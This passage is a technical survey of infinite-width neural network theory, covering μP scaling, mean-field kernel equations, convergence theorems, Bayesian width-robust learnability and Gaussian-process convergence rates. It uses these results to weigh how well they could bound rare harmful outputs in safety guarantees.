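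If the output weights have the usual size of 1/√n, then v·v is about 1 and the output changes by about ηn. To keep that change from blowing up, η has to shrink like 1/n, and then each hidden neuron changes by only about 1/√n. μP instead starts the output weights at 1/n. Then v·v is about 1/n, so the output and the hidden neurons both change by about η, which can stay constant as n grows.

The input layer needs an even larger learning rate. The gradient that reaches each of its neurons is about 1/n, and the number of input entries doesn't grow with n to compensate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, list the rules for every layer. Leaving out constants, they are:

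| Layer | Starting weight, kernel rule | Starting weight, μP | Learning rate, kernel rule | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | η | ηn |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | η/n | η |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | η/n | η/n |

It might seem simpler to copy the two-layer recipe and shrink the weights of every layer after the first to 1/n. But a sum of n terms of mixed sign and size 1/n is only about 1/√n, so the signal dies out. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes this collapse at initialisation, although such networks can still learn features after the first gradient step. μP avoids the problem by keeping the hidden weights at 1/√n. (Engineers mostly know μP as a way to tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.)

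Yang and Hu also proved that every feature-learning limit in their classification starts with an output of exactly zero and stays deterministic. Given the same examples in the same order, all random starting weights lead to the same function. In the fixed-kernel limit, by contrast, outputs vary across training runs with a Gaussian distribution.

### Equations for kernels that change

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describe the same limit without mentioning weights. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics for systems with many interacting parts. For each layer ℓ they follow two kernels,

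Φ_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = average over neurons of φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, s)),

G_ℓ(x, t; x′, s) = average over neurons of g(x, t) g(x′, s),

where h(x, t) is a neuron's input sum for the input x at training time t, and g is its suitably scaled gradient. In the limit neither kernel depends on the random starting weights. Multiplying Φ_ℓ by G_{ℓ+1} and adding up over the layers gives the neural tangent kernel at every moment. The output then follows the training equation from the fixed-kernel theory, except that Θ now changes with time.

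What remains is to find the kernels. A typical neuron in layer ℓ obeys

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ M(x, t; xᵢ, s) g(xᵢ, s) ds.

Here u is a Gaussian process with covariance Φ_{ℓ−1} that represents the random starting weights. The integral adds up the effects of all earlier updates, with a weighting M that depends on the kernels and the training errors. The constant γ₀ sets how strongly the network learns features. When γ₀ = 0, only u is left and the kernels stay fixed.

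These equations are circular because the kernels determine how a typical neuron behaves, and averaging over neurons gives the kernels. In the fixed-kernel limit, h is Gaussian, so the averages often have closed forms such as the ReLU formula. In the feature-learning limit, h depends on its own past through φ, which makes it non-Gaussian, and the averages rarely have closed forms. Deep linear networks, where φ(h) = h, are an exception because everything stays Gaussian and the equations reduce to matrix algebra.

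For other networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, simulate many random neurons, recompute the kernels from them and repeat until the old and new kernels agree. This takes polynomial time, whereas computing the limit exactly takes exponential time. It still requires a lot of computation and memory, because with N training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a matrix with NT rows and NT columns. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each kernel in every layer has a trillion entries.

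In their experiments, the solutions matched trained networks across a range of widths, depths and values of γ₀, including cases where approximations that assume small feature changes failed. The derivation keeps the number of examples and the training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. Language models, by contrast, train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer.

### What theorists have proved about training

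Chizat and Bach proved that if the mean-field distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum of the loss. Their main theorem has three substantial hypotheses: the loss is convex in the network's output; scaling up all of a neuron's weights by some factor multiplies its contribution by a fixed power of that factor, as happens with a ReLU; and the starting neurons cover every direction in weight space, which only an infinitely wide network can do.

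At a global minimum, Ψ is never negative, so no possible neuron could reduce the loss by growing. If training settled anywhere else, Ψ would be negative in some direction, and any neuron pointing that way would grow and reduce the loss further. Training preserves the coverage of directions, so some neuron always points that way, and the network cannot have settled there.

The theorem also needs a technical regularity condition, and the ReLU case requires an unusual way of writing the weights to make the gradients well defined. Chizat and Bach could not rule out that training never converges. The theorem does not give a convergence speed or a sufficient width. In a small experiment with a target made of four neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

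Adding noise makes it unnecessary to assume convergence. Mei and colleagues add random noise and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) to every step, and prove that the limiting distribution then always reaches a unique final state. The loss in that state exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks with the noise. However, their proof suggests that the time needed to reach it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron. The width they require grows exponentially with that time.

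Chen and colleagues proved that if the weights of an infinitely wide, deep μP perceptron stop changing, then the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is zero on every training example still in use. They call this derivative the error signal and write it χᵢ for the i-th example. With squared loss, a zero error signal means the network fits the example exactly.

The proof depends on linearly independent features. Let zᵢ be the last hidden layer's activations for training example i. A gradient step changes the output weights by a multiple of

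χ₁z₁ + … + χ_N z_N.

When the weights stop changing, this sum is zero. If the features zᵢ are linearly independent, every error χᵢ must then be zero. With linearly dependent features, nonzero errors could cancel in the sum, and training could stall while the network still got some examples wrong. Most of the work in the paper is proving that the features stay linearly independent at every layer and every training step, even as they change substantially.

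The assumptions about the data are mild. No two training inputs may be at right angles, and no input may have inner products of equal size with two others. The function φ must be smooth and avoid certain degenerate cases. This allows tanh and SiLU, which is common in language models, but excludes ReLU.

The corollary requires the weights to stop changing, which rules out some common losses. With the logistic loss for two classes, the error signal is −y/(1 + e^(y f)), which isn't zero for any finite output, so the weights never stop completely and the corollary doesn't apply. The same is true of cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use in pretraining.

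Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, study deep networks of finite width with smooth φ, squared loss, weight decay and continuous noise. Without assuming convergence, they prove that the training loss, averaged over starting weights and noise, falls exponentially to a floor. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK to stay above zero but allows the weights to move far from their starting values. The width must exceed the square of the number of training examples, even before logarithmic factors are included. With 50,000 examples and all constants equal to one, that is 2.5 billion neurons per layer.

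The theorem's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded, so it holds even for random labels. It therefore can't guarantee low error on new inputs. The theorem also applies to a training set that includes harmful answers, which the network would learn to reproduce.

### An advantage over every fixed kernel

The parity example showed that a fixed kernel can need trillions of examples to learn a function of ten hidden positions. A network that learns features can do much better if the data contain simpler clues along the way. Suppose each input is again a string of d random signs, but the label is

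y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the three positions could be anywhere in the string. This is a staircase function, in which every term adds one position to the term before.

The mean-field equation shows how training climbs the staircase. A neuron's weight on position j changes at a rate proportional to

a · E[(y − f(x)) φ′(w·x) xⱼ].

If w starts at zero, φ′ is a constant and f is zero. The average is then nonzero only for j = 1, because of the term x₁. Once a neuron has some weight on x₁, its φ′ varies with x₁, so the term x₁x₂ makes the average nonzero for j = 2. Weight on both x₁ and x₂ then makes the average nonzero for j = 3. If the label were only the last term, all of these averages would be zero at the start and the neurons would not move.

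A fixed kernel does not benefit in this way, because the last term is a parity and the earlier lower bound on a kernel method's average error still holds. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved in 2022 that, when the number of hidden positions is fixed, suitably trained two-layer mean-field networks can learn almost all functions with a staircase structure from a number of examples proportional to d.

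Similar results exist for other kinds of input. Yang and Hu cite a proof that the mean-field limit, unlike the NTK limit, can find a low-dimensional linear structure in the data, with error bounds that don't depend on the total number of input dimensions. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) uses the limiting equation to study polynomials that depend on a few hidden directions. (A Bayesian version of mean-field theory has its own theorem about which functions networks can learn.)

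For a safety argument, this means that a network may be unable to learn a harmful rule combining many features if the training data contain only the complete rule, but may learn it easily if they also contain its simpler parts.

### How closely a finite network follows the limit

At the start of training, the neurons are independent random draws. Training makes them interact, but in a wide network each neuron is affected by the others only through their average, so they remain nearly independent. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. This near-independence lets a theorem about ρ describe a real network.

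Mei and colleagues give an explicit bound for two-layer networks with bounded, smooth neurons that see each training example once. Up to time T, the loss of the finite network differs from that of the limit by at most

c e^(cT) · √(max(1/n, ε)) · (√(d + ln(n/ε)) + z),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²) over the starting weights and the data. Here ε is the step size, c is a constant that doesn't depend on n, and d stands for the number of weights per neuron. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) gives versions that don't depend on the dimension.

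The error falls like 1/√n when the steps are small enough, but grows exponentially with training time. With c = 1, training until T = 10 multiplies the error by about 22,000, and offsetting this increase takes about 485 million times as many neurons. Mei and colleagues don't expect to improve on this in general, because some training problems are unstable and small differences between networks really do grow.

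The dependence on z is much more favourable. Covering all but one training run in a billion requires a z of only about 4.6. So the theorem does bound the probability of a rare event, a run whose average loss differs greatly from the limit's.

Mean-field Langevin training can make the bound hold for all time by adding Gaussian noise at every step, usually along with weight decay. The noise gradually erases small differences, so they stop accumulating, and under suitable conditions the error stays at about 1/n however long training lasts. Glasgow and Bruna (2026) survey these results in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. They note that the guarantee usually relies on a log-Sobolev inequality, which measures how fast the noise mixes the neurons, and that reducing the noise enough to reach a low loss often makes the required training time exponential.

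Glasgow and Bruna also prove a bound that holds for all time without noise. Differences between a finite network and its limit grow at a rate at most proportional to the square root of the limit's loss, so the total growth is finite if that loss falls faster than 1/t². They bound the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over inputs. If the loss falls like t^(−b) with b above 2, the bound shrinks like n^(−b/6), or like 1/n once b reaches 6. Individual neurons may drift far from their counterparts in the limit even though the outputs stay close.

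The theorem covers only training of the hidden weights, and it implies that the limit eventually learns its target perfectly. Its constants are also very large, and one version multiplies d/n by an exponential factor of at least e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. With the remaining constants set to one, the bound is informative only for networks with more than 10¹⁷ neurons per input dimension. Real networks may follow the limit far more closely than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

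### Rare inputs

A bound on the average error also limits how often large errors occur, but showing that they are very rare this way can require an enormous network. Let e be the squared difference between the outputs of a finite network and its limit, averaged over the input distribution D. By Markov's inequality, the two outputs differ by more than δ on at most a fraction e/δ² of inputs. Suppose the output is again a danger score with a threshold of 1, and the limit's score is always below 0.5. The finite network then fails on at most a fraction 4e of inputs. If e is 1/n, where n is the width, this bound is 0.04% at width 10,000, and lowering it to one in a billion takes a width of four billion.

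Limited training data makes the problem worse. In Glasgow and Bruna's theorem, the part of the squared error due to having only N training examples falls as N^(−1/4). Reducing this part to one in a billion takes about 10³⁶ examples, even with the constants set to one, while testing the finished network directly takes about three billion.

Yang and Hu proved that the output of a deep network under μP converges, at each input separately, to the output of the infinite-width limit. The limit is deterministic, so its probability of failure on any given input, taken over training runs, is either zero or one. Intermediate probabilities come from fluctuations at finite width, which need a separate calculation.

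The size of those fluctuations can greatly affect the chance that a finite network's score crosses a threshold. Suppose the limiting score at some input is 0.9 and the finite network's score has a Gaussian distribution around it with standard deviation k/√n. At width n = 10,000, the chance of exceeding 1 is about 10⁻²³ if k = 1, but about one in 2,300 if k = 3. The theorem doesn't give k or show that the distribution is Gaussian that far from the mean.

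Even if the network matched its limit perfectly, p would remain unknown until someone worked out how often the limit itself fails. The dynamical mean-field equations give the limit's output at any chosen input, including inputs outside the training set, but only one input at a time. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion this way would mean solving for the output at billions of inputs.

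## A theorem that carries learnability between infinite and finite width

Most bounds linking a finite network to its mean-field limit concern the average gap between their outputs. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) instead prove that infinitely wide networks and networks of moderate width can learn the same functions from a reasonable number of examples. One step of the proof also gives a finite network that agrees with an infinite one on every input.

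"Reasonable" and "moderate" here mean polynomial in d, the number of input entries, that is, at most some fixed power of d. For d = 100, d³ is a million, while 2^d is about 10³⁰.

### Learning by reweighting random networks

The inputs are strings of d signs, each +1 or −1, with all 2^d strings equally likely. The target y assigns each string a number between −1 and 1, and the loss ℒ is the mean squared error over all strings. The networks are fully connected perceptrons of fixed depth, with hidden weights scaled as in μP and an output that averages over the n neurons of the last hidden layer.

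Learning here is Bayesian, so it involves no gradient steps. It starts from a prior, the distribution of networks whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers. Training data then reweight the prior, multiplying the probability of each network by

exp(−n β ℒ_train),

where ℒ_train is the network's loss on the training examples and β sets how strictly the data count. The reweighted distribution is called the Gibbs posterior, and a trained network is a random draw from it. With n = 1,000 and β = 10, a training loss that is lower by 0.01 makes a network e¹⁰⁰ times more likely relative to the prior.

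Gradient descent can produce samples from the posterior if every step includes weight decay and the right amount of random noise, and if it runs for long enough. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) uses this correspondence to analyse two-layer networks. Reaching the posterior may take exponentially long, however, as with the noisy training that Mei and colleagues studied. Ordinary training also lacks the added noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that taking the noise to zero before training to the end can give a different result from doing so afterwards, so noiseless gradient descent may reach a different solution from the one the posterior favours.

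### Reduced entropy

How hard a target is to learn depends on how often a random network computes it. At the 1/n output scale, a wide random network's output is close to zero. The network matches y only if the weights across its neurons have an unusual distribution, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n.

Coin tosses behave the same way. The chance of at least 75% heads in n fair tosses falls roughly like e^(−0.13n), and 0.13 is the cost per coin of such an unusual result. Vaintrob and Hänni define the reduced entropy of a target as the corresponding cost per neuron,

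S(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/n) ln P(ℒ ≤ ε),

where P is the probability under the prior and n goes to infinity. If S = 2, a random network of width 100 has a loss of at most ε with probability around e⁻²⁰⁰.

This per-neuron measure would be useless at the 1/√n output scale because it would tend to zero for every target as the width grows. Random outputs at that scale are already about one in size, so the chance that they land near a given target approaches a positive value.

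With the 1/n scale, every target has finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise the full table of answers. The important distinction is whether a target's reduced entropy is polynomial in d or grows faster.

### The equivalence

Take a family of targets, one for each d, and fix the depth. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that these four statements are equivalent:

- With polynomially many random training examples, the infinite-width Gibbs posterior has an expected loss that tends to zero as d grows.
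- The same is true of the Gibbs posterior at some polynomial width.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a loss that tends to zero.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial in d.

The third statement is not about learning. If a small network for the task exists, the Bayesian learner will find a good solution from a polynomial number of examples. Infinite width doesn't let it learn tasks for which no small network exists.

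A small network can compute a parity (about ten hidden neurons are enough for ten positions), so by the theorem the Gibbs posterior can learn parities from polynomially many examples, which a fixed kernel cannot do. But the mean-field equation for gradient descent, started with zero input weights, never begins to learn a bare parity. The Gibbs posterior is therefore a stronger learner than gradient descent in this case. The theorem bounds the number of examples, but not the computing time needed to sample from the posterior.

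### Cloning a small network

To get from a small network to low reduced entropy, Vaintrob and Hänni widen the network by cloning its neurons. Suppose a network of width W computes the target well. Copying every neuron m times gives a network of width n = mW. Each neuron then has m copies of every neuron below it, so dividing the hidden weights by m leaves its input unchanged. The output is an average, which stays the same when every term is repeated m times, so the wide network computes exactly the same function.

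A random draw has no chance of producing exact copies, so the proof allows a small tolerance ρ in each weight that it fixes. For each neuron, it fixes only about d + W + 1 numbers, which are the input and output weights and the total weight from each of the W groups below. The incoming weights can otherwise stay random, because their random parts cancel when the neurons within a group have the same activation.

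Each fixed number adds about ln(1/ρ) to the reduced entropy, plus a term that depends on how large the weight has to be. With d = 100, W = 50 and ρ = 0.001, this comes to about 1,040 per neuron before those extra terms. The amount doesn't depend on n, so the reduced entropy stays polynomial however many copies there are.

Low cost leads to low training loss. If the prior cost per neuron of reaching a training loss of ε is K, then the posterior's average training loss in a very wide network is at most

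ε + K/β.

With K = 1,000, setting β to 100,000 adds at most 0.01.

### Subsampling an infinite network

The opposite direction starts from an infinite network and keeps only finitely many of its neurons. In the last layer, this means sampling M neurons at random. If no neuron contributes more than 1 in absolute value to the average, then by Hoeffding's inequality the sampled average is off by more than δ at a given input with probability at most 2e^(−Mδ²/2). Multiplying this bound by 2^d, the number of possible inputs, bounds the probability of such an error on at least one input.

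For d = 100 and δ = 0.1, the product drops below one at just over 14,000 neurons, so some choice of that many neurons is accurate to within 0.1 on all 10³⁰ inputs. The required width depends on the number of inputs only through its logarithm, so a polynomial width can cover exponentially many inputs. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) builds on a similar idea, writing an infinitely wide layer as an integral and recovering a finite layer as a sample average.

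Hidden layers are harder because each sampled neuron originally took input from infinitely many neurons below and now needs new incoming weights from a finite sample of them. If learning had spread information across a huge number of weak patterns, no small sample would preserve that information.

Vaintrob and Hänni rule this out by splitting each neuron's input sum, as a function of x, into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel of the layer below. Each eigenvalue is the variance of that component under the prior. Because |φ| ≤ 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ of them can reach a cutoff λ. For λ = 10⁻⁶, that is at most a million directions.

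Directions above the cutoff are called active, and the rest lazy. The construction keeps what the neuron learned in the active directions, rebuilding it from averages over the sampled neurons. In the lazy directions, it discards the neuron's values and draws new ones from the prior.

Redrawing has little effect because the prior gives each lazy direction a standard deviation of at most √λ, so training can change it only slightly. For an average that depends smoothly on the neuron's value at one input, redrawing changes the average by at most c√λ, where c measures how strongly the loss affects the lazy directions. With λ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.001c. Low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial, and the same bound holds at every input.

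It would be simpler to delete the lazy part, but together the lazy directions can supply much of a neuron's variance. Taking φ of a noisy sum and averaging gives a different answer from taking φ of the sum without its noise. (If the output scale is smaller than 1/n, the lazy part becomes negligible and deleting it does work.)

The construction goes backwards from the output, and errors grow by a polynomial factor at each layer. It ends with a polynomial-width network f̂ that satisfies

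|f̂(x) − f∞(x)| ≤ δ for every input x,

where f∞ is the infinite network.

This also explains why low training loss carries over to new inputs. Networks with bounded width and weights form a fixed family, and with enough examples, every member's training loss is close to its true loss. A network drawn from the infinite-width posterior lies close to some member of this family, so if its training loss is low, its true loss must also be low.

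The proof uses cloning again to show that learnable targets have low reduced entropy. A small network can memorise the training examples, and cloning it shows that the posterior need not be far from the prior. If the posterior is accurate, accurate networks must already have had enough probability under the prior.

### The theorem as a safety guarantee

Agreement on every input is the kind of result a safety guarantee needs. Suppose an infinite network's danger score never exceeds 0.9, and the finite network's score is always within δ = 0.05 of it. Then the finite network's score never exceeds 0.95, so it stays below a threshold of 1 on every input, including one chosen by an attacker.

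But the proof constructs f̂ by sampling neurons from the infinite network. A company that trained its own network of the same width would get a different one. For a draw from the finite-width posterior, the theorem bounds only the mean squared error, averaged over training sets and over the posterior. Vaintrob and Hänni say that agreement on every input makes the finite and infinite learners agree as functions, but they prove this agreement only for the constructed network. They also don't claim that practical training algorithms find the Gibbs posterior.

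Deploying f̂ itself would avoid the mismatch, but building f̂ requires the neuron distribution of the infinite-width network, in which each neuron is a function on all 2^d inputs.

For a much simpler task, there is a result about networks that gradient descent actually produces. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) study targets that depend on the input through a single direction. They prove that a network with polynomially many neurons, trained by projected gradient descent, stays close to the infinite-width dynamics throughout training. In these problems, small differences between neurons grow at a rate at most proportional to the neurons' speed, which keeps the differences under control even when learning takes a long time.

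The available guarantee for the Bayesian learner is a mean squared error of ε. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with an error of at least t is therefore at most ε/t².

With ε = 0.01 and t = 1, up to 1% of inputs could have an error of 1 or more. The bound is exact for a network that is right on 99% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest. Lowering the bound to one in a billion requires ε = 10⁻⁹.

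The theorem allows such a small ε, but comparing training loss with true loss then requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε². With the constants set to one, that is more than 10¹⁸ examples here, compared with about three billion for testing the finished network directly.

The input distribution weakens the guarantee further. Suppose d = 100 and only a million of the strings are inputs that anyone would send. These make up less than one in 10²⁴ of all strings, so a network could be off by 1 on every one of them and still have a mean squared error below 10⁻²⁴. The choice of distribution therefore matters a great deal for rare failures, although Vaintrob's view that the Boolean inputs are a cosmetic assumption may be right for learnability.

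Reduced entropy might seem to offer a different route to a guarantee. If a harmless function and a harmful one fit the training data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds. A difference in reduced entropy of 0.01 per neuron in favor of the harmless function would then make the harmful one about e¹⁰⁰ times less likely at width 10,000, which would be a very strong bound on the chance that training produces it.

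The theorem determines reduced entropy only up to polynomial factors, so it can't show which of two simple functions has the lower reduced entropy. The definition also relies on mean squared error. If the harmful function differs from the harmless one by 1 on a thousandth of inputs, any network with a loss below 0.0046 on either function has a loss below 0.01 on the other. At ε = 0.01, many of the same networks therefore count as representing both.

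The theorem also requires a bounded activation φ, which excludes ReLU and SiLU, though Vaintrob expects that capping them at a high value would make little difference. It covers only infinite and polynomial widths, and the widths in between are left to a companion paper.

Depth is a more serious problem because the exponents in the polynomial bounds grow in proportion to it. If the required width at depth L were d^(2L), for example, a network with d = 100 would need 10⁸ neurons per layer at depth 2 and 10²⁰⁰ at depth 50. Vaintrob thinks the bounds could be practical at depths of two or three, but considers them purely theoretical for deep networks. He and Hänni hope to remove the dependence on depth by adding a smoothness condition.

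### Small circuits inside large models

Language models have many layers, and their width is far too small relative to their training data to count as infinite. Vaintrob conjectures that parts of them may still behave like infinitely wide networks. On this view, a large model contains many small circuits, each doing a simple job such as continuing a repeated phrase or counting forward through the days of the week. If a job is simple enough, it has low reduced entropy, and the model's width is effectively infinite for that circuit.

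The circuits would still affect one another, because they share a limit on total weight size. Vaintrob suggests that this competition acts as extra regularisation, pushing each circuit towards smaller weights than it would have alone. A model scaled by the kernel rule could then contain circuits that learn features as if they were in the mean-field limit.

The best evidence comes from small networks. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan point to work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a third. Their mean-field theory predicted the distribution of the neurons' weights in a Bayesian two-layer network and how much data the network needs to switch from memorising examples to generalising. The neurons use waves of different frequencies, much like those that researchers had found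 in networks trained by gradient descent.

Vaintrob and Greenspan also tested the idea that neurons respond only to the network as a whole. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two input variables, then trained 2,048 separate neurons, each reacting only to the finished network's output. The weights of these neurons formed nearly the same pattern as the original network's, and the combined loss was very similar.

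Neither experiment shows that a language model divides into circuits of this kind. A bound on p would also require a complete list of the circuits and an account of how they combine, since circuits that are harmless separately could interact to produce a harmful answer.

Vaintrob doesn't expect the conjecture to be a complete account. A single system can mix kernel-like and mean-field behaviour, so that neither theory alone describes it. He also advises caution in applying Bayesian results to real models, which learn by gradient descent, although he expects much of the mean-field analysis to carry over. In networks that aren't very wide, individual neurons may specialise, which would break the infinite-width description because it depends on averaging over many interchangeable neurons.

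## Convergence rates, and what they say about rare events

A limit theorem without a rate leaves open how wide a network has to be before the limit describes it well. For the Gaussian process limit, probabilists now have good rates, and in the simplest case they have proved that the rate can't be improved. Most of these results are for untrained networks, so the probabilities are over random weights. They are still a useful test, because if the most precise comparisons available are too imprecise for rare events, comparisons for trained networks probably are too.

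### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Let F be the output of a finite network at some input, and G the output of its Gaussian limit. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability over all events A:

d(F, G) = max over A of |P(F ∈ A) − P(G ∈ A)|.

If this distance is 0.01, the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. Two weaker versions cover fewer events. The Kolmogorov distance uses only events where the output exceeds a threshold, and the convex distance uses events where the outputs at several inputs jointly fall in a convex set.

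Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the outputs themselves are. Imagine drawing F and G together, in whatever way keeps them closest while leaving each with its own distribution. Then

W₂(F, G)² = the smallest possible average of (F − G)².

W₁ uses the average absolute gap instead, and W_p uses the average of the p-th power.

Two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still be as far apart as possible in total variation distance. For example, if we round a Gaussian variable to the nearest millionth, the Wasserstein distance between the rounded variable and the original is at most half a millionth. But their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the rounded variable always lands on a set of values that the original almost surely misses.

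### Rates before training

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a single input, the total variation distance and W₁ are both at most C/n. The result holds for fully connected networks with fixed depth, Gaussian weights and hidden widths proportional to n. It covers almost any φ used in practice, including ReLU, as long as the limiting variance isn't zero. They also proved a lower bound of C₀/n, so no better rate is possible under these assumptions.

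Nearly all of this work relies on the fact that the output is exactly Gaussian once the last hidden layer is fixed, because it is then a weighted sum with Gaussian weights. Its variance depends on the hidden layer and differs from the limiting variance by about 1/√n. The variance is too high for some hidden layers and too low for others, and to first order these errors cancel on average, which leaves an error of order 1/n and explains the rate.

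For outputs at several inputs, Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√n in the convex distance and conjecture 1/n. Celli and Peccati's *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) proves a rate of 1/n in total variation, provided that the limiting covariance matrix is invertible. This condition can fail in simple cases. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the matrix is singular if the inputs include both x and 2x.

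Other theorems allow weights that aren't Gaussian. In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) proved a rate of 1/√n in the Kolmogorov distance and W₁ at one input. She assumes a Lipschitz φ (one with bounded slope), Gaussian biases and weights with enough finite moments. Unusually, she gives the constant in full. For one hidden layer, the product of two of its factors exceeds 10²⁰, so with the other factors set to one, the bound is informative only above width 10⁴⁰. Her theorem also lets the depth grow with the width, but only like the cube root of log n. Taken literally, this condition allows a depth of less than two at width 10,000.

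*Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) requires no condition on the covariance matrix, but its bound on W₁ shrinks very slowly with width. With two hidden layers, the bound falls roughly like n^(−1/36), so halving it takes almost 70 billion times the width.

Language models use more complicated architectures, and Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, cover many of them at once. A tensor program is a list of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions that can reuse weights, as a recurrent network does. For Gaussian weights and Lipschitz functions, Agazzi et al. proved that W_p is at most of order 1/√n for every p.

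They extend the result to attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. The extension requires a non-degeneracy condition on the Gaussian limit. It also divides the attention scores by n, whereas transformers usually divide them by √n. With √n, the scores would remain random in the limit, and the result would need a different proof.

### Whole regions of inputs

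A comparison at finitely many inputs doesn't control what happens between them. For smooth φ, Favaro and colleagues compare the network and the Gaussian process as whole functions on a ball, but the rate drops to n^(−1/8). If the constant is one, getting the error down to 0.1 requires a width of 100 million.

*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, October 2026) recovers the 1/√n rate for any bounded, closed region of inputs. Its theorem bounds W₂ with the gap measured at the worst input in the region, which is the right measure for a guarantee covering every input there. The theorem requires one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and a polynomial φ.

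The proof compares the two functions on a grid. Earlier bounds got worse as the number of grid points increased, so nobody could refine the grid without limit. Wiederhold and colleagues show that for a polynomial φ the error per point stays the same, and then let the grid become infinitely fine. Polynomials of bounded degree can't have narrow spikes, so a bound on the average error gives a bound on the worst-case error.

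That last step multiplies the constant by (r + 1)^d, where r is the degree of φ and d is the number of input entries. For a quadratic φ, this factor is 9 when d = 2 and about 10³⁷⁴ for images with 784 pixels.

### A rate after training

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, extended the comparison to networks that have been through gradient descent. They consider one hidden layer with the 1/√n output scale, squared loss and very small training steps. At each test input,

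W₂² is at most of order ln n / n,

where the limit is the Gaussian distribution that the fixed-kernel theory predicts for that moment in training.

The theorem assumes standard Gaussian starting weights, a positive definite NTK matrix on the training inputs, and an activation function φ that is bounded and Lipschitz, with a derivative that is also bounded and Lipschitz. This excludes ReLU, although the theorem's authors expect the result to hold for it. The network must also be wide enough for the training data. The main term contains the factor 1/λ³, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix, so this factor is a million when λ = 0.01.

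A second term grows with training time t like t⁸. It comes from unlucky starting weights, for which the network's own kernel may be nearly singular and its training hard to control. Many earlier theorems exclude such weights and so hold only with high probability. Mosig García and colleagues include them and bound their contribution, which an argument about rare training runs requires. The term becomes negligible at large widths if t grows no faster than some power of n, but they don't know whether t⁸ is the true growth rate.

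They also tested the theorem by training 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, all on a single training example. The measured distance fell as a power of the width. 10,000 networks per width are enough to check the bulk of the distribution, but not events rarer than about one in 10,000.

| Result | Setting | Comparison | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Untrained, any fixed depth | One input, total variation and W₁ | 1/n |
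| Agazzi and colleagues | Untrained, general architectures | Fixed inputs, W_p | 1/√n |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Untrained, one hidden layer, polynomial φ | Whole region, W₂ | 1/√n |
| Mosig García and colleagues | Trained, one hidden layer | One input, W₂ | √(ln n / n) |

### Why additive errors fail for rare events

All these bounds are additive, meaning that they cap the difference between the finite network and its infinite-width limit. Suppose the total variation distance at width n is exactly 1/n, and the limit gives a harmful output a probability of one in a trillion. At width 10,000, the finite network's probability could still be anything up to about one in 10,000. Lowering the probability in the limit doesn't help, because the error term stays the same. Certifying a probability of one in a billion would require a width of about one billion.

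Wasserstein distance takes one more step. Suppose F lands in the harmful set A. Then either G is within δ of A, or the gap between F and G is more than δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of such a large gap is at most W₂²/δ². Therefore

P(F ∈ A) ≤ P(G ∈ A enlarged by δ) + W₂²/δ².

Suppose the limit's danger score has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the threshold is 1. With δ = 0.3, the probability that its score exceeds 0.7 is about 10⁻¹², so nearly the whole bound comes from the second term. Lowering that term to one in a billion requires W₂ below about 10⁻⁵. With all constants set to one, the required width is about 105,000 if W₂ = 1/n, 11 billion if W₂ = 1/√n, and 290 billion at the rate for trained networks.

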